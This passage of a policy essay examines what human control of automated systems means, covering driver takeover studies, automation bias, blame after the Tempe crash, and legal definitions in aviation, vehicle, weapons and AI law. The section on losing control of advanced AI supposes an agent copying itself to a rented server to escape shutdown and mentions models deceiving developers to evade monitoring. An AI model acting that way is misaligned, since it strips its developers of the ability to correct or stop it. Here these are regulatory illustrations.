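An average can be misleading even without extreme cases. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8 per cent of these drivers would have needed more than the seven seconds that experimenters commonly allow. The situation wasn't urgent,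 though, so some of them could probably have responded faster.

Drivers also need time after they first touch the controls. Liang and colleagues compared the total time that various studies recommended with the time that drivers took to begin acting. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to begin and had another 6.00 seconds to deal with the situation. An inspector who checks only that a driver can reach the brake within three seconds would miss most of what a safe takeover requires. However, drivers who are warned very early may treat the alert as a false alarm.

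The later *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also associates alerts with faster takeovers. But it associates urgent requests with takeovers 36.7 per cent slower and heavy traffic with faster ones, while Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers with urgent requests and slower ones in heavy traffic. It also found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, and with moderately more crashes. Reacting faster may not be what causes the crashes, since emergencies can cause both quick reactions and crashes.

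Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and simulators could make people look either slower or faster than they are. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants have less reason to hurry. But many participants take over several times and get faster with practice, and anyone who never reacts is left out of the average. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the experiments. This does not establish that ordinary drivers are that fast, because the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

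### After the driver takes over

Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads. They collected 16,446 short recordings from 364 drivers whose cars could steer and set their own speed under supervision. They excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when its driving system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

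This sounds worse than it is. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a truck that is moving at a steady speed, and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. The time to collision is four seconds. To avoid hitting the truck, the driver has to slow down by at least

5² ÷ (2 × 20) = 0.625 m/s²

but the time to collision starts to rise at once only if she slows down by more than

5² ÷ 20 = 1.25 m/s²

A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² will avoid the truck, although her time to collision falls slightly at first. Wang and Zhou estimate that within five seconds, the car had stopped gaining or the time to collision had recovered in about three-quarters of the cases where the car was closing in.

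Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. After the takeover, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40 per cent of these cases.

The recordings also show that drivers often step in for good reasons. Wang and Zhou used drivers' braking after takeovers to model how a person would have followed the vehicle ahead. They then looked at 1,887 approaches with the driving system on, 308 of which ended in a takeover. The more urgently the car closed the gap compared with the modelled driver, the more likely the real driver was to take over. This held when they compared approaches within the same drive.

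But every recording in the collection contains a takeover, so the collection excludes drivers who failed to react at all. Wang and Zhou can therefore show how people intervene, but not how often they fail to. Many of the drives also came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with openpilot, a driving system that can also record the car's built-in one. These volunteers may pay more attention to automation than most drivers.

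### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) studied participants who spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car and whose only task was to watch the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the work demanding and stressful, so drivers who miss hazards may still be making an effort. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that 60 licensed drivers in another simulator study also often missed hazards, and did worse the longer they rode.

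People also lose attention when they drive manually, so the decline during automated driving has to be compared with the decline during manual driving. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues made this comparison on real roads in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Participants drove four models of car, both manually and with partial automation, while responding to a separate detection task. Their performance on the task declined more with the automation on. Performance also differed between the cars, which Biondi and colleagues attribute to the design of the displays and controls. A driver who is slow to respond to a test signal may well be slow to notice a pedestrian too, although the tasks are different.

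Not every study finds a clear decline. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* tested 20 people in a simulator for 42.5 minutes and found no significant effect of time on at least one of its measures. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The psychologist Peter Hancock raises the more basic objection that the decline is mainly a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make people keep watch when they have no reason of their own to do so. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that similar failures occur outside the laboratory, for instance in surveillance and military monitoring. Even if Hancock is right, if imposing such a task causes the decline, Vasquez's job as a safety driver could have caused it too, because Uber also made her keep watch over a machine.

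Drivers can still choose to be more distracted than the task of monitoring makes them. None of these experiments shows that an ordinary loss of attention leads someone to stream a television show. Calvert and colleagues write that distraction while monitoring is "not purely by choice", which suggests that it may be partly a choice.

### Checking a program's advice

A person who checks a program's advice may have plenty of time and still fail to correct it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on such advice. It includes following bad advice despite evidence against it, and overlooking a problem because the program didn't mention it.

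Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All of them could see the image and were free to disagree with the suggestion, so they met the ability definition.

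Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time has a job similar to a radiologist's, often with less information to examine. If nearly all the requests are harmless, the job also resembles a safety driver's, and the approver's attention may decline for the same reason. This is an inference from other kinds of work, though, and agents differ greatly in how well they explain what they are about to do.

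Many governments nevertheless rely on human checks. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe them. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance about faulty programs and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposes requiring an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a program, and allowing the public to review that evidence.

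Green's proposal is sensible because human checks sometimes work. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But where people were better than the system at the task, the combination did better than either. A human check is therefore most promising where people are good at recognising the system's mistakes. Where the system is better overall, people may overrule it when it is right.

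### When human intervention works better

Practice helps drivers, whose second takeover was one second faster than their first. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new kinds of alerts. But a second takeover in the same experiment is an easy test, because the driver has just learned what to expect, whereas a safety driver may go months between emergencies.

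More time helps up to a point. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to meet the researchers' target for collisions. Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict how long each driver will need and send the alert early enough to allow for it. Cameras that track a driver's gaze could help with the prediction, since looking away strongly predicts a slow response, though poor light can interfere with them. This only works if the car detects in time that it needs the driver's help. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and tracking Vasquez's gaze would not have made it early enough.

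A camera can also prompt a driver to look up before anything goes wrong, as Uber's cameras did after the crash. This has an advantage over a hazard alert because the software doesn't have to detect the hazard first. But a driver can face the road without paying attention to it, so a regulator would want to know whether drivers who get the prompts notice more hazards.

People who check advice may do better if they can't accept it immediately. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that, for example, made people reach their own decision before they saw the program's. These designs reduced reliance on bad advice more than showing an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants happy users may remove them.

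Aviation shows that people can work safely with a great deal of automation. In their 2024 chapter, Calvert and colleagues report 1.08 accidents per million flights, and attribute this partly to systematic training, thorough incident reporting and the gradual introduction of automation in collaboration with pilots. They contrast this with the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In those crashes, faulty sensors gave wrong readings to a new automatic system. The pilots were professionally trained and had their hands on the controls, but they didn't know the system was on board. Such comparisons can't show how much each safeguard contributes, because airlines have adopted many of them together.

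Operators of systems that automatically hold a ship in position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Calvert and colleagues blame badly designed alarms for part of the panic. When something went wrong, many sounded at once, and the operators struggled to work out what was happening. An alert that shortens a driver's reaction time in a simple experiment may therefore help less when many others sound at the same time.

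### Who gets the blame?

Observers tend to blame the human even when the machine has also failed. Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car* describes an experiment in which participants read about fatal accidents in cars with two drivers, one able to override the other. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the human much more than the machine, whether the human had made the original mistake or had failed to correct the machine's. The researchers worried that the public might react too weakly to machine failures.

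TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports evidence against the idea that people blame the human simply because they overestimate what the human could do. Its participants recognised that partial automation made drivers less able to avoid a crash, but still held the drivers primarily responsible. They may have thought that a driver who agrees to supervise a car takes on the blame for supervising it badly. This is a reasonable view if the driver understood how hard the task would be.

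Both experiments used imagined crashes. A jury hears much more about the people involved and may hear from experts on attention, which could change whom it blames.

Such drivers can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology, and the company behind it, by taking the blame when the system fails. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the system they were working in.

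The experiments support Elish's claim that people readily blame the human. They can't establish her further claim that this blame is misplaced, because that depends on what the operator could reasonably have done. The Tempe crash partly fits her account, since only Vasquez faced charges despite Uber's role. But Vasquez had time to act and wasn't watching the road, which fits less well.

The attorney Sheila Polk raised the question of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Research on attention can help establish what that person would have seen, for instance by testing how many hazards people notice after 19 uneventful minutes, but it can't determine what they should have seen. If most people in that seat would have missed Herzberg, a court could conclude that Vasquez did nothing unusual, or that nobody should accept such a job without a way to stay alert, or that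 Uber should never have offered it.

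## How do laws define control over automated systems?

Courts and licensing offices have to apply the words of a statute or treaty, so they can't choose which notion of control to use. Lawmakers have adopted different notions for aircraft, cars, weapons and AI models, and have sometimes used two in the same law.

### Authority over a flight

US federal aviation regulations, as published in the online eCFR, define "operational control" as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". Authority is a right to decide, so a person can have it without flying the aircraft or being on board. For example, a rule on shared aircraft, reprinted in *Clarification of Operational Control* on the flight-training site Angle of Attack, puts an owner in operational control when the aircraft is carrying passengers or property on her instructions, provided she also has the rights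 and is subject to the limits set out in other rules.

A pilot's control differs from operational control. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the pilot in command "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft", including over the rest of the crew. For some commercial flights, the company that holds the operating certificate is responsible for operational control and must list everyone it authorises to exercise that control. According to a handbook from the NBAA, the US association for business aviation, operational control is far broader than handling an aircraft's controls and often affects people with no physical part in the flight.

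A company can also hold legal authority while exercising little of it. After a business jet ran off the runway at Teterboro, New Jersey, in 2005, NTSB's *Operational Control* reported that operational control had commonly been little more than a procedure for locating flights. Under the heading "Loss of Operational Control," it described an arrangement that let a company called Platinum act as the carrier in practice, although another firm held the certificate. The phrase meant that the certificate holder had stopped supervising flights made in its name, and it would have applied even if every flight had landed safely.

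In this sense, Uber had operational control of the car in Tempe because it decided when test drives began and what rules they followed. Amara's delivery company had operational control when it launched the drone. After the storm began, the company still had the right to end the flight but no way to do so. A hijacker can redirect an aircraft but has no right to.

In US joint military doctrine, operational control is also a kind of authority, namely the authority to organise subordinate forces, assign them tasks and objectives, and give the direction needed to accomplish a mission. It ranks below the full authority of a combatant commander and above tactical control, which covers the detailed direction of movements. Michon's levels of driving reverse this order, with the operational level at the bottom and the tactical level above it. An officer may therefore use "operational control" of a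 military truck to mean commanding its use, while a traffic psychologist may mean steering it.

### Two kinds of control in one Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes closer to the notions philosophers debate. It limits "control" to control of a vehicle's motion, which is roughly the operating definition. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The act thus treats monitoring separately from control, so one can describe Vasquez's job without deciding whether watching counts as controlling.

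Read literally, the definition has the odd result that Uber's car would have started to travel autonomously when Vasquez looked down, because she was no longer monitoring the road, and stopped doing so when she looked up. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), avoid this by basing the test on what the vehicle needs. A vehicle that needs someone to watch and step in to keep it safe or legal isn't capable of travelling autonomously, whether or not anyone is watching. Uber's car needed such a person, so it would have failed the test.

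The ability definition appears in Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*. When an authorised vehicle's self-driving feature is on, a "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who is "in position to exercise control" of it but isn't controlling it. This person generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, so the ability to take the wheel isn't enough to make someone criminally liable for the driving. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence.

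The Act also supplies the deadline that the ability definition lacks. A vehicle may issue a "transition demand", which asks the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand
- the period is long enough for that person to prepare and take over
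- the vehicle keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime
- the vehicle gives another alert when the period ends
- the vehicle deals safely with a person who fails to take over

The person's immunity ends when the period does, whether or not they have taken over. Someone who did nothing is still protected if the offence results from the vehicle's failure to meet the last requirement. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which no regulator could have considered enough time to prepare. But the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, so whether people get a fair chance to take over depends on the figure that regulators choose.

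Some journeys have no user-in-charge. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle when nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so, unless it has an authorised feature for such journeys and a licensed operator oversees it. If the vehicle kills someone during an unlicensed journey, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The licensed operator has "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" on the journey, and a separate company must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The Act gives both of them duties but does not describe either as being in control.

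The heading above this offence is "Road vehicles used without human control", and the offence doesn't apply to a car whose user-in-charge is reading a newspaper. The heading thus counts being in a position to take control as human control, although under section 1 no individual is controlling the car. This inconsistency causes few problems in court because each provision is specific enough, but a journalist could truthfully report either that such a car is under human control or that it isn't.

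These provisions were not yet in force when the law firm Shakespeare Martineau (SHMA) reviewed the Act in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

### A driver who is only deemed to exist

The original text of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, published by the United Nations, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. It also sets a requirement for the driver's ability: "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Another article requires drivers to have their vehicles under control so that they can take proper care and perform every required manoeuvre, and to be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead.

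That last duty is easy to test. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², as in the earlier example. If she can see only 40 metres at night, her highest permissible speed v satisfies

1.5v + v² ÷ 14 = 40

which gives v ≈ 15.4 m/s, or about 34 mph. A driver doing 43 mph on that road doesn't have the control the Convention requires, even if she is alert and her brakes are perfect.

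Driving software made these duties hard to interpret. *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a legal article on the road conventions, describes one reading under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. Some automated vehicles would then have no driver and would break the treaty. The parties to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* accepted two relevant amendments, in 2015 and 2022, according to its official record. The first still assumes that there is a driver, but it allows systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

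The second amendment removes that assumption. Eight governments set out its text in the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) document *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. Such a system exercises "dynamic control", meaning it carries out all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to move the vehicle. These functions correspond to Michon's two lower levels, and the definition explicitly includes monitoring the road.

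The treaty and the British Act therefore divide driving differently. Uber's software moved the car, so under the Act's definition it controlled the car. But Uber relied on Vasquez to watch the road and to brake hard in some emergencies, so the software didn't carry out every function and lacked dynamic control. Both laws would have classed the car as something less than self-driving, but they would have given opposite answers to the question of whether its software was in control. (Neither law applied in Arizona, since the United States isn't a party to the 1968 Convention.)

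The amendment deems the requirement for a driver to be met without making anyone the driver, so it doesn't specify who takes over the driver's duty to keep the vehicle under control. That depends on each country's own law, and the amendment has no effect outside the countries that permit such vehicles.

### Control in tort law

In tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, a court doesn't have to identify a single driver. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, makes control central to deciding who should pay. This suits negligence cases, because knowing what each party controlled helps a court see which precautions that party could have taken. Vasquez controlled where she looked, while Uber controlled the number of people in the car and the rules for braking. In many countries, a court could find both careless and divide the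 damages between them.

An employer may also have to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. To decide whether someone is an employee, courts have traditionally asked whether the company had the right to control how that person worked. Here, as in aviation, control means authority. A company can have this authority over a safety driver even if no manager could have reached the brake.

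The weakness of a control-based approach is that it must choose a definition of control. If only the person at the wheel counts as controlling a car, the manufacturer may escape liability for the car's design. The causal definition would rule out almost no defendants.

### Oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly uses the word "oversight". Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include, for example, some programs that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

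- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state

The last two items describe an ability to intervene. The others add conditions about the person, so the article requires more than the ability definition does. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements would rule out both the hired "responsible person" who understands a delivery robot but can't affect it and a clerk who can press the stop button but doesn't know when to.

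Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, though, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The radiologists who followed false suggestions might have done so even after being taught about it. Green's proposal to require evidence that oversight works would be stronger.

For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by face recognition, the law requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each checker accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 per cent. But if the same misleading photographs tend to fool both checkers, so that the second accepts 60 per cent of the false matches that the first accepted, both will accept 12 per cent, which is still fewer than one checker would accept alone.

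These high-risk duties are not yet binding. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 largely does not apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through its rules on vehicles.

### Judgment and control in war

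The US Department of Defense uses the word "judgment" rather than "control" in the central rule of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so the required judgment can come before activation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the rule requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

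This is close to Wood's defence of control through advance limits. The directive also has a rule that covers the case of the vehicle that made its own detour. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing, so the commander's silence would not count as permission.

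The requirement depends mainly on the word "appropriate", which the directive doesn't define. A defensive gun that stops incoming missiles may need no human decision for each shot, while a weapon that attacks people in a town may need a great deal of human judgment. The department applies the word through testing, legal reviews and senior approval of certain weapons. An outsider can check that the reviews took place, but has little basis for disputing a finding that the level of judgment was appropriate.

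Other governments have sought international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible text. Its May 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. Its measures included limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates. Under such a text, an officer who set suitable limits on a weapon could have enough control over it even if nobody could recall it.

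Shortly before the convention's review conference in November 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the conference's task as discussing what could form the basis of a future instrument. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

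The conference ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that the experts have two years to develop the instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

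Both descriptions are fair. States have agreed for the first time within this convention to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they haven't agreed that it will be binding. No treaty yet defines how much human control such a weapon requires.

### Losing control of advanced AI

Rules on the most capable AI models usually describe loss of control rather than control itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. It describes the risk as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This adds a standard of reliability to the ability definition. A company that could shut down a model at any time but never checks on it hasn't lost control in this sense, though it may soon lose it.

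California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the largest models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, so whoever applies the law has to decide what the term means. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

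The phrase "developer or user" is also a problem because the two can want different things. If a criminal tells a model to help with an attack and the developer's safeguards make it refuse, the model escapes the user's control while remaining under the developer's. Because of the damage threshold, the law doesn't treat such a refusal as a danger, but the threshold doesn't settle whose control matters.

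The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for much graver scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way of regaining it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) argue that definitions vary so much in scope that they hinder preparation for the risk. They propose three grades based on the severity and duration of the harm: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

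Suppose a software agent copies itself to a rented server. For three days its developer can't shut down the copy, then finds and deletes it. Nobody is hurt, and the only cost is the server bill.

| Definition | Did the developer lose control? |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for three days |
| SB 53, as a reportable loss of control | No, because nobody died or was injured |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, because the developer could find and delete the copy |
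| Stix and colleagues | At most a deviation, because the harm was slight and brief |

These answers mostly reflect different purposes. A company's engineers should want to hear about the copy at once, because the next one may be harder to find. A state deciding when to mobilise its emergency services can reasonably wait for something worse. But the different wordings make counts hard to compare. A regulator using the California wording could report no losses of control in a year when engineers using the European wording recorded dozens.

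Making harm part of the definition also has a drawback. A developer that couldn't shut down the copy lacked control over it even if nobody was hurt, and whether anyone was hurt depends partly on luck, such as what the server was connected to. Stix and colleagues' grades are useful for deciding how strongly to respond, but a developer who wants to know whether its controls work needs to record failures even when they cause no harm. California partly recognises this. Without requiring an injury, it also counts certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if they show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

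### Can a vague standard be better than a precise one?

"Appropriate", "effectively" and "reliably" are vague, but there is a case for leaving them vague, because lawmakers don't know what machines they will be regulating in ten years. If the Vienna Convention had required drivers to keep both hands on the wheel, the rule would have been precise but useless for a car that parks itself. The duty to have the vehicle "under control" has lasted since 1968 because people could apply it to cars that didn't exist when it was written.

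Precise rules are easier to evade than broad standards. If a rule requires only that someone be able to brake, a company can comply by using a tired operator. A standard of effective oversight lets a court ask whether that operator had a realistic chance of braking in time.

Vague wording can also help states agree. Those that would never accept a rule requiring a human decision before every shot may accept "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would give them a shared text to debate.

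One argument for specific rules is fairness to the person being judged. Someone like Vasquez can go to prison for failing to control a car, so she should know beforehand what the law requires. She would know from a rule such as "take control within ten seconds of the alert", but under "exercise appropriate control", a jury decides what she should have done only after someone has died, when almost any lapse looks inappropriate.

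A vague standard also lets whoever applies it decide what it requires. The Department of Defense, for example, decides which level of human judgment is appropriate for its own weapons. States that adopt a vague phrase may not have agreed on anything if each carries on as planned and calls that appropriate. And a standard that every machine meets doesn't help engineers decide what to build.

Whether a vague legal standard works depends largely on how it is applied after it becomes law. A vague duty of care works for drivers because courts have applied it to many collisions and published their reasons, so lawyers can usually predict how the next case will be decided. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also starts with a vague requirement, that vehicles be "acceptably" safe, but it requires ministers to publish principles for applying it. These principles must aim to make the vehicles at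 least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. Regulators can then turn the principles into tests.

A vague rule about autonomous weapons may stay vague for decades, because armies keep most of the evidence secret and few courts are in a position to review an attack. This strengthens the case for precise limits, even if some turn out to be clumsy. A treaty could, for example, set a maximum time that certain weapons may operate without a new human decision. Governments would argue about the number, but an investigator with the weapon's records could tell whether its users had obeyed the limit.

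## How can a definition of control be tested against practice?

Vague and precise rules about control both need to be tested. Van de Poel notes that case studies in conceptual engineering typically stop once someone has proposed a new conception. He suggests adding a stage in which people try out the conception, see whether it serves its purpose better, and adjust it. For control, they could use five tests. All five require a coherent definition, because a self-contradictory one doesn't clearly determine which cases count as control.

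### Paired cases

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine an employer who uses a program to score recorded job interviews. The employer sets a pass mark and gets a list of the candidates who reach it, with no explanation of the scores. Suppose the employer then asks two recruiters, Ruth and Ben, to check the rejections and lets both reinstate anyone. Ruth has 20 minutes per candidate, watches each interview and sees what lowered the score, while Ben has ten seconds per candidate and sees only a name and a score.

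The test is to apply a definition to pairs like this one and compare the results. If the definition gives Ruth and Ben the same control over the rejections, that counts against it. Ben will catch few of the program's mistakes, and it would be unfair to blame him for the rest, so the test covers both reducing risk and assigning responsibility fairly. The ability definition fails because both recruiters are physically able to click "reinstate".

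Changing one detail of a case at a time shows what a definition counts as control. If Ruth loses the authority to reinstate anyone, she should lose control of the rejections, however well she understands the program. Under the definition of meaningful human control, she might still have control, as the robot company's "responsible person" did, unless the definition also requires that she be able to act.

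A definition can also give different results for people who should get the same result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature but not with the humidity. Similarly, Ben shouldn't count as having control just because the employer calls him a "senior oversight officer".

Whoever writes the pairs can choose ones that suit a favourite definition, so supporters of rival definitions should each contribute some.

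### Planted failures

Engineers can introduce faults into a machine, in a simulator or on a closed track, and count how many harms each arrangement for control averts. Supervisors must not know when a fault is coming, and faults should be rare, because people watch a machine less closely when it hardly ever fails. If arrangements that score higher on control avert no more harm than those that score lower, that counts against the definition, although this test checks only whether control lowers risk.

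In a hypothetical example, a town compares two versions of a delivery robot. In one, an attendant watches by video and can press an override button. The other has no override but can travel only on park paths closed to cars. Engineers plant 100 failures in each version, and each failure would cause a collision if the robot had neither safeguard.

| Planted failure | Number | Averted by the override button | Averted by the restricted area |
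|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't detect a car | 80 | 10 | 78 |
| The robot doesn't detect a pedestrian | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 81 |

Under the ability definition, people control only the robot with the button, so ranking the two arrangements by that definition puts the less safe one first. The difference in safety is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 100 failures in each version, the true gap is probably between 48 and 70 percentage points.

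The override is still worth adding. If the two safeguards work independently of each other within each row, a robot with both would avert about 91 of the 100 failures.

The choice of failures matters a great deal, however. If 20 of the 100 had involved cars and 80 had involved pedestrians, the same success rates would have given

override: 20 × 10/80 + 80 × 12/20 = 50.5 averted

restricted area: 20 × 78/80 + 80 × 3/20 = 31.5 averted

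and the ability definition would have ranked them correctly. The town should therefore base the mix on records of real faults. It should also subtract any collisions that the safeguards themselves cause, for instance when an attendant stops a robot in front of a bicycle.

### Fair blame

This test starts from a real accident or a planted failure. One group applies the definition to identify who was in control. A separate panel, which doesn't know the first group's answer, examines the records to decide who had the knowledge, time and means to prevent the harm. Knowledge includes what a person should have known, and means include authority as well as physical ability.

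A definition loses support if the person it identifies lacked any of the three, or if it misses someone who had them all. Keeping the panel separate stops people from adjusting their idea of control to fit the blame they already wanted to assign.

In Tempe, Vasquez had the means to brake and, by the NTSB's estimate, would have had enough time if she had been watching. The panel would still have to decide what she should have known. Its members might disagree about that, but the test would have identified the point in dispute. The test can't establish guilt, because even someone with the means, time and knowledge to act might have an excuse.

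For a fair comparison with meaningful human control, the group applying the ability definition should add a knowledge condition to it.

### Cheapest compliance

A regulator could pay a few engineers and lawyers to satisfy a definition as cheaply as possible, then put the result through planted failures and the fair-blame test. If the cheapest arrangement protects nobody, or merely supplies someone to blame, that counts against the definition. This test checks both purposes and, unlike the others, deals with firms that want to satisfy a rule without changing much.

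Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an imaginary car that comes close to the minimum the ability definition requires. The driver must stay alert at all times, but the car doesn't check whether they do, and its manufacturer advertises how much the car can do by itself. When the car needs help, it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. A camera that monitored the driver would cost money without improving compliance.

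Every firm already complies with the causal definition, since somebody has always influenced the outcome. To satisfy the definition of meaningful human control, a firm could set a low threshold for tracking and pay one engineer to study the machine and sign a statement accepting that people may blame her. A firm that has to limit where its machine operates could draw the boundary around the whole country. The operating definition is harder to evade, because somebody has to perform the task, but a firm might give that person only a minor part of it.

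A cheap way to meet a definition of control can still be a good one. Keeping a robot on park paths may cost less than hiring attendants, and in the invented trial it prevented more harm.

### Agreement

One way to test a definition is to have independent assessors apply it to the same records, without conferring, and judge whether a system was under control. If they accept the same facts but often disagree in their verdicts, that counts against the definition. The test is indirectly relevant to both safety and accountability. Inspectors can't enforce a safety rule that each of them reads differently, and people can't know in advance what they will have to answer for if assessors disagree about what the definition means.

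Suppose two assessors each judge 50 machines. In this second invented example, they agree on 40, and each of them finds 25 of the machines to be under human control. Two people who gave that many positive verdicts at random would agree on 25 machines on average. A statistic called kappa measures how far the assessors have gone beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have gone:

kappa = (40 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) = 0.6

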